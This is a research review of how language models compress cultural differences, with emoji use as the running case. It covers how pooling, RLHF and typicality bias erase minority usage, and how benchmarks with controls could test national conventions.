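| GPT-5.4 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 22% |

Claude's shortfall, the distance between its compression and 1, fell by 69%, from 0.59 in English to 0.18 in local languages. But its pattern accuracy barely improved, so much of the extra spread may have come from the languages themselves. For example, if a model gives slightly harsher ratings when the text is in Turkish, Turkey will look more distinctive whether or not Turks are stricter.

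To check this, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. They measured how much a model's estimates rose for each one-point rise in the surveyed rating. For Claude, switching from English to each country's own language nearly doubled the spread between countries but barely changed this measure, at 0.40 and 0.41. The extra differences matched the survey more closely for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but not for GPT-5 or Claude. With only four countries, none of these changes is very certain.

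Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a cleaner comparison because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. On this measure, a model scores 1 if it fully recovers the differences between the two countries and about 0 if it recovers none of them. The four models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, so they evidently didn't distinguish the two countries in either language. The comparison is a little harsh because the Saudi survey left out kissing, the behaviour models handled best, but it shows why an Arabic prompt can't substitute for knowledge of a particular Arab country.

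Other studies suggest that the country's name matters more than the language. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages. Naming a culture brought the models' answers closer to people's answers than changing the language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), prompts in the user's own language moved Claude towards collectivist values but Gemini towards individual autonomy.

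Average scores can hide such effects. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which includes a test of cultural sensitivity, found an average score of 47.5% in both English and local languages across seven countries. Scores were higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and in English for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan, though most of the differences were small. A possible reason is that much of the travel writing and scholarship about non-European countries is in English.

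Older models had similar trouble with moral values. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o overestimated how much people in Western countries cared about moral principles and underestimated how much people elsewhere did. Prompts in local languages didn't remove the error.

### The models' own picture of America

Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate the scenarios without naming a society. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. Claude's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second.

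But the answers weren't especially close to Americans' own survey answers. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close their surveyed norms were to each model's answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The default culture is therefore the model's own version of America. Perhaps naming the United States hardly changes a model's answers, so its "American" answer is mostly its general one. The ranking is compatible with the good results on American norms, because many societies have similar norms, and a fairly accurate set of answers can still be closer to several other societies' norms than to American ones. It also fits the emotion survey in which six models reversed the American pattern.

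### Missing knowledge or a poor question

The results don't show whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts fail to bring it out, but there is some evidence for the second explanation. When Eriksson and colleagues asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in a society, instead of asking for the average survey rating, all four models differentiated societies more, though compression was still only 0.46 to 0.55. GPT-5 and Gemini, which reasoned before answering, had the two highest pattern accuracies, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to reasoning. Even these two models' estimates did not come close to the measured spread.

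The choice of question also matters in other surveys. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a 2026 comparison of prompts about values, found that three of four models did best when asked to forecast how people in a country would answer rather than to play a person from that country. Eriksson and colleagues already asked for a forecast in their main prompt, so replacing role-play with forecasting can't be the remedy here.

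A badly presented scale can even reverse the order of countries. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models answer 42 questions as people from 30 European Social Survey countries. When the scale consisted only of numbers, a model ranked countries backwards on some questions, and describing the ends of the scale in words corrected this. The everyday-norms prompt described both ends, so it probably avoided this problem.

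Wang also found that averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries estimated countries' levels better than any of the models did. A model's estimate for a country may therefore contain little beyond what one could guess from the region.

### What carries over to informal writing

None of the 150 scenarios concerns emoji, slang or how to end a message, so there is no reason to expect the same compression of 0.43 to 0.49 for French use of heart emoji or Brazilian use of *kkkk*. The study also asked models to estimate opinions, not to write messages. But there is still a risk that a model with a good overall score has learned very little about how countries differ. The two measures can detect this for emoji too, if the human data are good enough.

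The human data are also limited, because on average 70% of a society's respondents were students, and local teams recruited them in different ways. Averages from students alone correlated at 0.98 with the full averages, partly because students made up most of the full sample. Asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its pattern accuracy only from 0.28 to 0.30. The samples also agreed fairly well with representative surveys on broader values, at 0.73 to 0.85. But everyday norms differ less between societies, so uneven recruitment could distort those differences more. Splitting a sample in half can't reveal a bias that both halves share. The models' true pattern accuracy may therefore be somewhat higher than measured. A student sample would be a greater problem for informal writing, since older and younger people in China read the same smile emoji in opposite ways.

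Models also have difficulty with change over time. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate norms twenty years earlier and compared the implied changes with an older survey of 26 of the societies. Gemini got the direction right for 65% of scenarios and the other models for 46% to 52%, while always answering "more permissive" would have scored 56%. Emoji habits have changed a good deal since the French data of 2015, and most of these models would be poor at identifying which habits are out of date.

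## Why averaging removes minority usage

A model can represent countries as more alike than they are, even when its training data record the differences between them. Most stages of training combine data from many groups, and some also make common choices even more frequent in the model's output. An invented example shows what each step removes.

Suppose Group M sends 90% of all messages and Group F sends the remaining 10%. Every message contains one emoji, and the category "other" counts as a single emoji to keep the arithmetic simple.

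| | Hearts | Tears of joy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group M | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Group F | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Pooled usage | 23% | 47% | 30% |
| Pooled usage, squared and rescaled | 14.5% | 60.7% | 24.7% |
| Always the likeliest emoji | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The pooled figure for hearts is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%. Hearts are Group F's favourite, but they come last in the pooled data. A model that reproduced pooled usage perfectly would differ from Group M's use of hearts by 3 percentage points and from Group F's by 27.

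Post-training and low temperature settings then tend to sharpen the probabilities, making likely choices more likely. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. This lowers the probability of a heart from 23% to 0.23² / (0.23² + 0.47² + 0.30²), or about 15%. If the chat service always picks the most likely emoji, it never sends a heart.

A model told which group it is writing for could in principle preserve that group's usage. Pretraining rewards accurate predictions from the preceding text, so after a clear sign that a message is from Group F, the best prediction is 50% hearts, however few messages Group F sends. Pooling alone therefore can't explain why minority usage disappears. Either the model had too little data to learn Group F's habits, the conversation didn't indicate the group, or the model didn't use that information.

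Naming the group in the prompt doesn't undo the sharpening, though. Squaring Group F's own probabilities raises hearts from 50% to 66%, and always picking the most likely emoji produces only hearts. Sharpening can therefore remove a minority's favourite emoji from the pooled data, and can also exaggerate its use into a caricature when the prompt names the group.

### Adding data from the smaller group

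Adding more data from Group F does little for a model that can't tell the groups apart. Doubling Group F's messages raises the pooled share of hearts from 23% to about 25%. Giving both groups equal weight raises it to 35%, which is wrong for both. Local data helps mainly by giving the model more chances to learn what Group F does and which clues go with it.

No published study appears to have tested this directly by adding one country's informal messages to a model's training data and comparing its emoji use before and after. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) reviewed over 50 papers on related questions. The amount of training data in a language is one of the strongest predictors of how well models perform in it, but models that are fluent in a language still mishandle local norms. Results tended to improve when native speakers supplied examples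 or preferences. That fits the Iranian politeness study, in which training on pairs of suitable and unsuitable replies more than doubled Llama's score where etiquette called for *taarof*. Such pairs are much more targeted than additional Persian text would be.

The nearest controlled evidence concerns survey answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small models on people's answers to two American surveys and the World Values Survey. They measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical:

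C = Σ p²

Dividing the model's C by the human C gives a ratio that is 1 when the model's answers are as varied as people's, and 2 when the model has half as many effective choices. Three of the four models started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough human answers to learn from, all four came close to 1 on all three surveys. Too little variety is therefore not inherent to language models or to training on example answers.

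However, a model can match a group's variety while getting its usage wrong. In the invented example, C is 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38 for Group M and also 0.38 for Group F, so a model that wrote to Group F exactly as Group M writes would get a perfect ratio of 1. Training on a group's own answers probably brings a model closer to those answers, since the training rewards this, but the ratio can't confirm it.

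### One reward for all raters

Developers also train chat models on ratings. People compare two replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give a higher score to the reply they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model so that its replies earn higher scores. The usual formula for the comparison is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores.

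Suppose raters compare two replies that differ only in their last emoji. Group M makes up 90% of the raters, and all of them prefer the tears of joy. The other 10% belong to Group F, and all of them prefer the heart. A reward model with no information about who is rating can do no better than predict that the heart wins 10% of the time, so it scores the tears of joy higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The score difference would be the same if all the raters belonged to one group and each chose the heart one time in ten, so it can't be used to distinguish a firm disagreement between groups from occasional indecision by individual raters.

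Reinforcement learning then amplifies the gap. It normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets the penalty's strength. The best result under that penalty multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward. In the pooled data, hearts make up 33% of replies that end in one of the two emoji. They fall to 5% when β is 1 and to 0.6% when β is 0.5. Without a penalty, the model would give only the majority's answer, however small the majority. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of a 51–49 split.

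Some developers settle disagreements between raters by majority vote before training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) warns that this can erase minority views. If three raters drawn at random from the 90–10 split vote on each pair, the heart wins the majority for only 2.8% of pairs.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested a real reward model. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences, varied how many raters came from each group, and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

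| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the damage happened as soon as the groups became unequal. At 2 to 1, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss. A developer might not notice, because testing the model on raters in the same proportions as the training data gives 69% accuracy for both the balanced mix and the 10 to 1 mix (last column). *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that a pooled average can conceal failures for particular groups.

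Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy is to learn a separate reward for each group, then train the chat model for whichever group currently fares worst. In one of their tests, GPT-4 compared the trained models' replies with the starting model's. Judged by the minority's preferences, the model trained on the 10 to 1 mix won 45% of comparisons, so training had if anything made it worse for them. The model trained for the worst-off group won 60%. Each figure is uncertain by several points because the test used only 50 prompts, but two further sets of preferences gave results in the same direction.

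The remedy needs enough minority raters. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated a small version of the experiment and found that the minority needed about 20% of the ratings before it approached parity. Group F, with 10%, would fall short, as would nearly every country in a worldwide pool of raters. Their method therefore uses everyone's ratings to learn what all groups have in common, and each group's own ratings to learn only how that group differs. This worked better than learning an entirely separate reward for each group, especially for small minorities. A country's raters would only have to teach the model their own habits, such as that a reply might end in a heart, and not general requirements such as answering the question.

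### Options that raters never see

Even a balanced set of raters can choose only among the replies they are shown, which developers usually sample from a model. If the model uses hearts 23% of the time, 35% of sets of four replies contain no heart. After the squaring step, this rises to 53%. Raters from Group F then cannot express their preference in more than half of the comparisons.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in real models, though it studied values instead of emoji. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked the best of four replies to each. Three of the four replies came from sets the researchers had curated to differ in values, such as religious comfort or secular advice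 for someone in mourning. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely.

People's choices varied widely within every country, while nearly all the models' English replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression. By the study's measure, those replies matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model produced four replies in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because different wording can express the same values.

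Asking one model to write all four replies together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%. The researchers then tested whether models could learn a preference from such sets. Models trained on the varied sets beat their originals roughly 70% to 90% of the time, while those trained on ordinary samples, even from 21 different models, did so only about as often as chance.

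This is good evidence that the choice of candidates limits what ratings can teach. The training experiment shows that a model can learn a consistent preference, but not how well the method works with real raters who disagree, because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results. To allow tests with real raters, Zhang, Milli and colleagues released the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries, with two-thirds of the comparisons in languages other than English. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement instead of averaging it away. For emoji, the equivalent step would be to include in each set of candidates replies with a heart, with another emoji and with none.

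### The preference for typical answers

Raters may also prefer familiar text, whichever group they come from. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and add it to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a reply, r_true is the reply's real usefulness and ε is noise. The probability that the base model gives the reply, π_ref, stands in for how typical it is. If α is above zero, typical replies earn extra reward. After reinforcement learning with penalty β, the best model is

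π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several replies are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ matters. The squaring in the invented example corresponds to γ = 2, which occurs when α equals β. A heart and a laughing face may well be equally useful at the end of a friendly message, so this bias should affect emoji most.

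To estimate α, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still found the more typical reply more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

Equally correct replies may still differ in usefulness, though. A clear, well-organised reply may be more probable and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects quality rather than familiarity. The estimate of 0.57 also can't be put directly into the formula for γ, because it is based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

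Ratings also can't explain all of the lost variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had successive versions of the model Tulu 3 70B write poems, and scored how much the poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. Training on example answers reduced this to 20.8%, and training on preferences then reduced it to 10.8%. The larger drop came before the preference training, as it did for the spread of countries in OLMo 2's answers.

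Some uniformity may arise before post-training. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) compared how eight models and 72 Americans judged 270 emotional situations, for instance how pleasant each was or how much effort it took. The models judged different instances of one emotion much more alike than people did, though some of the human variation is noise because fewer than four people on average rated each situation. In OLMo 3 7B, the pattern was already present after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and later stages left it unchanged. This suggests that the human ratings used in post-training are not the only cause.

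Zhang, Yu and colleagues' remedy is Verbalized Sampling, a prompt that asks a model for several replies and the probability of each. It made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. After preference training, Tulu kept about 67% of the base model's variety with this prompt, compared with 24% with an ordinary one. The model must therefore still have been able to produce the variety that this prompt recovered, but the result doesn't establish why ordinary prompts fail to produce it. A direct test of typicality bias would train two models on the same ratings, with the bonus for typical text removed from one model's copy.

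Verbalized Sampling may not need the probabilities either. People rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 with an ordinary prompt, 2.93 when the model wrote a list of jokes, and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that Verbalized Sampling did no better than asking for all the answers.

A more basic limit is that Verbalized Sampling aims to recover what the model learned in pretraining. When a model was asked for US states this way, its probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large pretraining collection. In the invented example, complete success would raise hearts from 15% to the pooled 23%, still 27 points below Group F's own rate, because the technique reverses the sharpening but not the pooling.

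### Naming the country

Only information about the group can reverse the pooling, and the easiest way to supply it is to name the country in the prompt. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveys over 375 papers on culture and language technology, more than 70 of which propose prompt-based methods. But in the everyday-norms study, models given each society's name still estimated less than half the real spread between societies.

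Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, separated the effect of the country's name from the effect of other information. They built 9,261 scenarios from the Cultural Atlas, a set of online guides to customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party in Indonesia, where the guide says people don't open gifts immediately. Three models gave free advice on what to do, and two other models judged whether the advice fitted the guide:

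| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country nor norm | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

Naming the country helped every model, and it helped most where the default was worst. When the country wasn't named, the advice fitted five English-speaking countries better than the others by 22 to 26 points, and naming it reduced that gap to 7 to 9 points. Some of the original gap may come from the guides, because the Australian broadcaster SBS publishes them and they probably focus on foreign customs that would surprise an Australian.

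The last row shows that when the prompt included a false statement about the country's customs, the models mostly followed it and did worse than when they had no information at all. A chatbot that looks up French emoji habits could therefore do worse than one that relies on its training, if the page it finds is wrong or outdated. Arif and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models on examples with false norms. The models' advice then fitted the guide 85% to 93% of the time despite the false statement, even for countries left out of the training, but the training made them slightly worse when the stated norm was true.

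Caricature is harder to detect with this kind of test because the benchmark always counts the documented custom as the right answer. A model that put a heart in every message to Group F would score 100%, even though Group F uses hearts only half the time. The imitated posts about American politics, which contained too many rainbow emoji, show that such caricature can occur.

Sharpening can make country prompts produce both caricature and differences that are too small, because it inflates the likeliest choice and usually shrinks the rest. Suppose a third group uses hearts 30% of the time, tears of joy 40% and other emoji 30%. This group uses hearts more than Group M does, but squaring its probabilities cuts hearts to 26%. A national preference for an emoji therefore avoids shrinking only if that emoji is also the group's most used, in which case the model is likely to exaggerate the preference.

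Assigning a model a role doesn't restore natural variety either. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, giving the models different demographic identities changed their ratings but left emotions as uniform as before. A model told to write as a French person may just switch to repeating a different typical answer.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model that fails to follow a convention may never have learned it, or may have learned it without using it. Only the first problem requires new data. The name "Indonesia" contains no information about gifts, so if adding it improves a model's advice, the improvement must come from knowledge the model already had. By that reasoning, Arif and colleagues' results show a good deal of unused knowledge. Giving models both the country and the true norm improved their advice by 44 to 53 points over giving them neither. The country's name alone produced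 30% of that improvement for Llama, 43% for Gemma and 52% for Qwen.

The rest isn't all due to missing knowledge. For some scenarios, the researchers added a sentence about a relevant value, such as the importance of not offending others, without stating the custom. This improved the advice by 8 to 13 points over giving the country alone. The sentence may have helped the models use a custom they had learned, although it also made some answers easier to guess.

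Arif and colleagues also point out that the models chose the right behaviour from two options more often than they produced it in free advice. With the country named, Llama scored 75.6% when choosing and 58.2% in free advice. Guessing could explain this gap, so it may not mean that free advice leaves out customs the model can identify. If Llama could identify the right behaviour for 51% of the customs and guessed the rest, it would choose correctly about 76% of the time. The same calculation gives 67% for Gemma and 75% for Qwen, close to their scores for free advice.

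Evidence from inside the models is stronger. A model passes information from each token in a prompt to later ones through a mechanism called attention, which operates over many successive layers. Arif and colleagues gave Llama and Gemma a false norm, then blocked attention to the words that stated it. The share of suitable answers rose from 18% to 58% for Llama and from 14% to 67% for Gemma, almost exactly the shares reached when the prompt did not include the false norm. The false norm had therefore overridden the correct knowledge without erasing it. Blocking attention to those words only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 produced 73% of the full effect. True norms entered at the same depth as false ones, which suggests that the models do little to check a statement about a country against what they have learned.

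The researchers also measured how far naming a country moved a model's internal state just before it began to answer. Naming the United States moved it least in all three models, so a prompt that named no country left them in roughly the same state as one that named the United States. Country names that moved the state further also tended to improve the advice more, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. This fits the everyday-norms study, in which most models defaulted to their own version of American norms.

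Models may also retrieve knowledge more easily in one language than in another. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, traced the internal steps by which Gemma 2 2B completed sentences about seven countries, and scored the overlap between those steps from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.54 between English sentences about Spain and about Mexico, but only 0.03 between English and Spanish sentences about Spain. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because writing a Spanish word takes different steps from writing an English one. But if models also retrieve knowledge through different steps in each language, that would help to explain why DeepSeek followed Persian etiquette much better in Persian than in English.

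These are small or medium-sized models, and the customs come from published guides that were probably in the models' training data. Nobody has written a comparable guide to how often Peruvians send a sparkle emoji. Knowledge of conventions like that is more likely to be missing from a model, and a better prompt won't supply it.

### The case for a shared default

It can be useful for a model to write in much the same way for everyone, because many messages cross borders. A French manager writing to colleagues in Brazil and the United States may be better off with emoji that all of them read alike. Users can also learn what to expect from a consistent assistant. If raters prefer typical replies partly because they are easier to understand, removing that preference could make replies less clear. A shared default plausibly helps readers, but no study appears to have tested whether people from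 several countries understand it better than adapted writing.

This argument doesn't favour pooled usage over other defaults. In the invented example, the pooled default is very close to Group M's usage but far from Group F's, whereas a default of 35% hearts would be 15 points off for each. Where an emoji has conflicting meanings, as the plain smile does for younger and older people in China, no average makes its meaning clear, and a model should probably leave it out.

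The stronger objection to adapting is that it can require guessing who the user is. In Zhang, Milli and colleagues' survey, each of the five countries had substantial numbers of people with traditional preferences and of people with secular ones, so nationality was a poor guide to what any one person wanted. Even a correct national figure can mislead. Group F's 50% could mean that half its members always send hearts and the other half never do. A model that used hearts half the time would then match the group's average without suiting any of its members.

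In principle, a user's own messages are a better guide than their nationality, but models can still overuse emoji, as they did when imitating political posts. Asking the user is more reliable, and often the user has already said where the reader lives. If someone wants help with a birthday message to a friend in Lyon, the model can follow French conventions without assuming anything about the user.

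## Choosing the human data and the test questions

A test question could ask a model to write a birthday message to a friend in Lyon. If the model ends the message with a heart, it may have learned something about France, or it may send hearts to everyone. To find out which, testers need data on what French people send in the same situation, and a set of questions that separates knowledge of France from the model's general habits.

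### Whose messages to count

"French users" is too vague a group to collect data on. A first test could define the group as people aged 18 to 30 who live in France and write to their friends on WhatsApp, mainly in French, in early 2027. The test also needs a specific situation, such as wishing a close friend a happy birthday.

The platform matters because, as Shi notes, earlier counts of emoji often come from public posts, and people may use them differently in private messages. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) adds that emoji use varies between online communities, so an investors' forum would be a poor guide to how friends write to each other.

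No published count fits this definition. The Kika data are from 2015, and the newer national tallies give rankings without shares. Researchers would therefore have to measure reference usage themselves, most simply by giving people the same task as the model. They could ask 300 people in France and 300 in French-speaking Belgium to write the birthday message on their own phones, with or without emoji. People may write more carefully for researchers than for friends. To check for this, some participants should also donate birthday messages they have actually sent.

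Suppose 45% of the French participants and 30% of the Belgians include a heart (invented figures). With samples of this size, the 15-point difference is uncertain by about 8 points either way, which is precise enough to show that the French are more likely to include one. The samples are too small to compare rare emoji, because one that 1% of people use would turn up about three times in each country.

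Researchers also have to count emoji the same way for people and models. Some emoji are several characters joined together. The heart on fire, for example, is a red heart, an invisible joining character and a flame, so a program that splits it will count a red heart by mistake. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), which had models respond only in emoji to sentences in three languages, found that splitting emoji like this inflated the average count by 15%. The error ranged from 5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 32% for DeepSeek V3.2, enough to distort the comparison between models.

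### Four kinds of question

Models can describe a convention without following it, so a test should approach the same convention in several ways:

| Ability | Sample prompt | Human data for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a national preference | "Which emoji do young adults in France use more, as a share of all the emoji they send to friends, than young adults elsewhere?" | Emoji shares in France and several other countries |
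| Interpret an emoji in a message | "A student in France texts a friend: *J'ai encore raté mon train* 😭 (I missed my train again). What does the emoji express?" | What French readers take it to mean |
| Write for a named country | "My friend Camille and I live in France. She turns 25 on Saturday. Write the text I should send her, in French." | Messages French people write for the same occasion |
| Write from implied context | "My friend Camille and I live in Lyon. She turns 25 on Saturday. Write the text I should send her, in French." | The same messages |

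The two writing prompts differ only in the place name. If a model uses clearly more heart emojis for "France" than for "Lyon" over many runs, it isn't making full use of the city name as a clue to the country. The model can surely identify Lyon's country, but it may not be able to do so from subtler clues, such as a phone number or the name of a shop. For those, researchers should also ask it separately where the user lives, as Miao and colleagues did in their study of measurement units. Both prompts place the writer and the reader in the same country, because otherwise it would be unclear whose conventions the model should follow.

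Neither writing prompt mentions emoji, because mentioning them would suggest that the user wants one. *Two Emojis of Difference* instead told models that they "MUST respond with 1-5 emojis". That works for studying which emoji models choose, but not for measuring how often they use them.

The train message has no single correct reading. If 70% of French readers think the crying face shows amusement and 30% think it shows real distress, a model that mentions both is more accurate than one that mentions only amusement. The test should also include emoji that French people read the same way as everyone else, to catch models that invent special French meanings.

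### "Associated with", "most used" and "more used than elsewhere"

Small changes to the recognition question change its correct answer:

| Wording | Evidence that settles it | A defensible answer for France |
|---|---|---|
| "associated with people in France" | What people link with the country | A croissant |
| "most used in France" | Counts from France alone | A crying face, on Baidu's keyboard in early 2025 |
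| "more used in France than elsewhere" | Counts from France and other countries | Hearts, on the Kika keyboard in 2015 |

The first wording, which produced ChatGPT's croissant, invites a stereotype, and a model can often answer the second correctly by naming the most popular emoji worldwide. Only the third tests a national preference, but "elsewhere" could mean the whole world or a few countries, and "more" could refer to the difference in share or to the ratio. The prompt has to specify the same comparison group and measure that the researchers used for the human data.

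It is also useful to ask in which country a given emoji makes up the largest share of emoji use. A model that has learned only that hearts are popular can name them as a common emoji in France, but it will struggle to say whether their share is largest in France, Germany or Japan.

### Control prompts

A good score for France means little until we know what the model does for everybody else. Suppose researchers ask three models for the birthday message many times, always in French, and count how many messages contain a heart (the figures are invented):

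| | No country named | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 30% | 45% |
| Model A | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Model B | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| Model C | 25% | 30% | 45% |

All three models match French usage exactly. But Model A sends hearts at the same rate for every country, and that rate happens to match the French one. Model B adjusts when the prompt names a country but treats French-speaking Belgians as if they were French. Only Model C distinguishes the two groups, and without the first two columns it would look no better than the others.

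Models do sometimes confuse countries that share a language. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested everyday knowledge about 16 countries and regions in *BLEnD* and found that GPT-4 scored about 32 percentage points lower on North Korea than on South Korea when asked in Korean. Most of the wrong answers about North Korea that they reviewed took a South Korean point of view, and 18% used words found only in the South. The gap between Spain and Mexico was just 4 points, so a shared language doesn't always come with such a large gap. For emoji, the comparison is informative only if people in the two countries use them differently. If Belgians turned out to send as many hearts as the French, Model B would be right.

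Each prompt should also come in several versions, with different names, ages and phrasings, so that the result doesn't depend on one sentence. Myung and colleagues used two versions, a direct question and one that told the model to act as a person from the country, and averaged the scores. For emoji, it would be better to report the two scores separately, because role-play may lead a model to exaggerate.

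The last control is the language of the prompt. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 pairs of languages and places, including France. GPT-4.1 answered 78.6% of the short questions about France correctly in French and 67.4% in English. For Morocco, it did better in English (43.4%) than in Arabic (31.2%). Some of these gaps may come from the marking, since a program compared each answer with a list of accepted words, and a right answer in English may not match the translation on the list. Emoji largely avoid this problem because a heart is the same character in both languages. Researchers can write the instructions in English and in French, ask for the same French message each time, and compare the results directly.

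### Answers a model may have memorised

The French preference for hearts has been in the news since 2016, so a model may simply repeat that reporting. A correct answer about France would therefore be weak evidence that the model can describe countries whose emoji habits nobody has written about.

The new version of BLEnD shows how much published answers can distort a test. The original questions had been public since 2024. On the newly collected questions, the top-ranked team and plain GPT-4.1 had the same average score, 59.5%. On the old ones, the team scored 97.8% for Ethiopia in Amharic, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4.1, and 100% for China in Chinese, compared with 74.2%. The most likely explanation is that the team's system had access to the old answers.

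Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers had trained some models on the old questions. Another possibility in this case is that the published answers were among the documents the team's system searched before GPT-5.2 wrote each answer. A model asked about French use of heart emoji could likewise have seen published answers in training or find them through search. An emoji test should therefore record whether the model can search the web, and be run separately with search on and off.

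The best protection is to use unpublished data. The company that runs the model receives the questions as soon as the test begins, but researchers can keep the human figures private until the test ends. They should pick emoji from the new data that one country uses unusually often, and drop any that web search results link to that country.

Fresh data can include habits that arose after the model's training data ended. The model couldn't have learned these, so a wrong answer shows only that it is out of date. New measurements of an old but little-known habit make a fairer test. Japan's sweat drops are too well known, since manga fans have explained them many times, but Portugal or Peru probably has habits that no journalist has noticed. Famous cases like the French hearts can stay in the test if researchers score them separately. A model that does much better on these than on obscure preferences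 of similar size is probably relying on what people have written about emoji.

### What existing benchmarks cover

Building a new test is a lot of work, so it is worth checking whether an existing one would do. Many later tests follow BLEnD's design. Native speakers from each of 16 countries and regions suggested questions, such as what snack preschool children commonly eat, and the researchers turned them into 500 templates that work for any country. At least five people from each place then answered every question. A model's answer counted as correct if any of those people had given it.

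BLEnD covers food, sport, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure, but not how people write. Its results are still relevant to emoji because GPT-4 gave stereotyped answers. It frequently answered questions about food in West Java with *seblak*, a famous local dish, regardless of the specific question. Reviewers who examined wrong answers about Ethiopia judged 48% of them to be stereotypes.

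*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to everyday use. Its 2,610 questions cover 51 countries and regions in 14 languages. Each describes a situation without naming the country, so the model has to infer it from the language, institutions and other clues. That makes *CulturALL* a good template for the implied-context questions. One of its 16 topics is language, which includes idioms and levels of politeness. But the answers have to be short and objective, so the model never writes a message, and French isn't one of the languages.

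Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.5%, compared with 37.9% without it. These scores are low partly because Lin and colleagues tried to make questions harder if two or more of three earlier models answered them correctly, and left out any that every configuration in the final test got right. The scores therefore don't mean that models fail most everyday requests.

CULTUREMINE, the survey by Chakraborty and colleagues, is a searchable catalogue of research rather than a benchmark, and it includes 320 papers that contribute datasets. Of its nine categories, the closest to emoji use and informal writing is "sociolinguistic competence", the ability to understand and produce language as a group's members expect. The catalogue includes datasets on slang and honorifics, so researchers have begun to test informal expression, though mostly one feature at a time.

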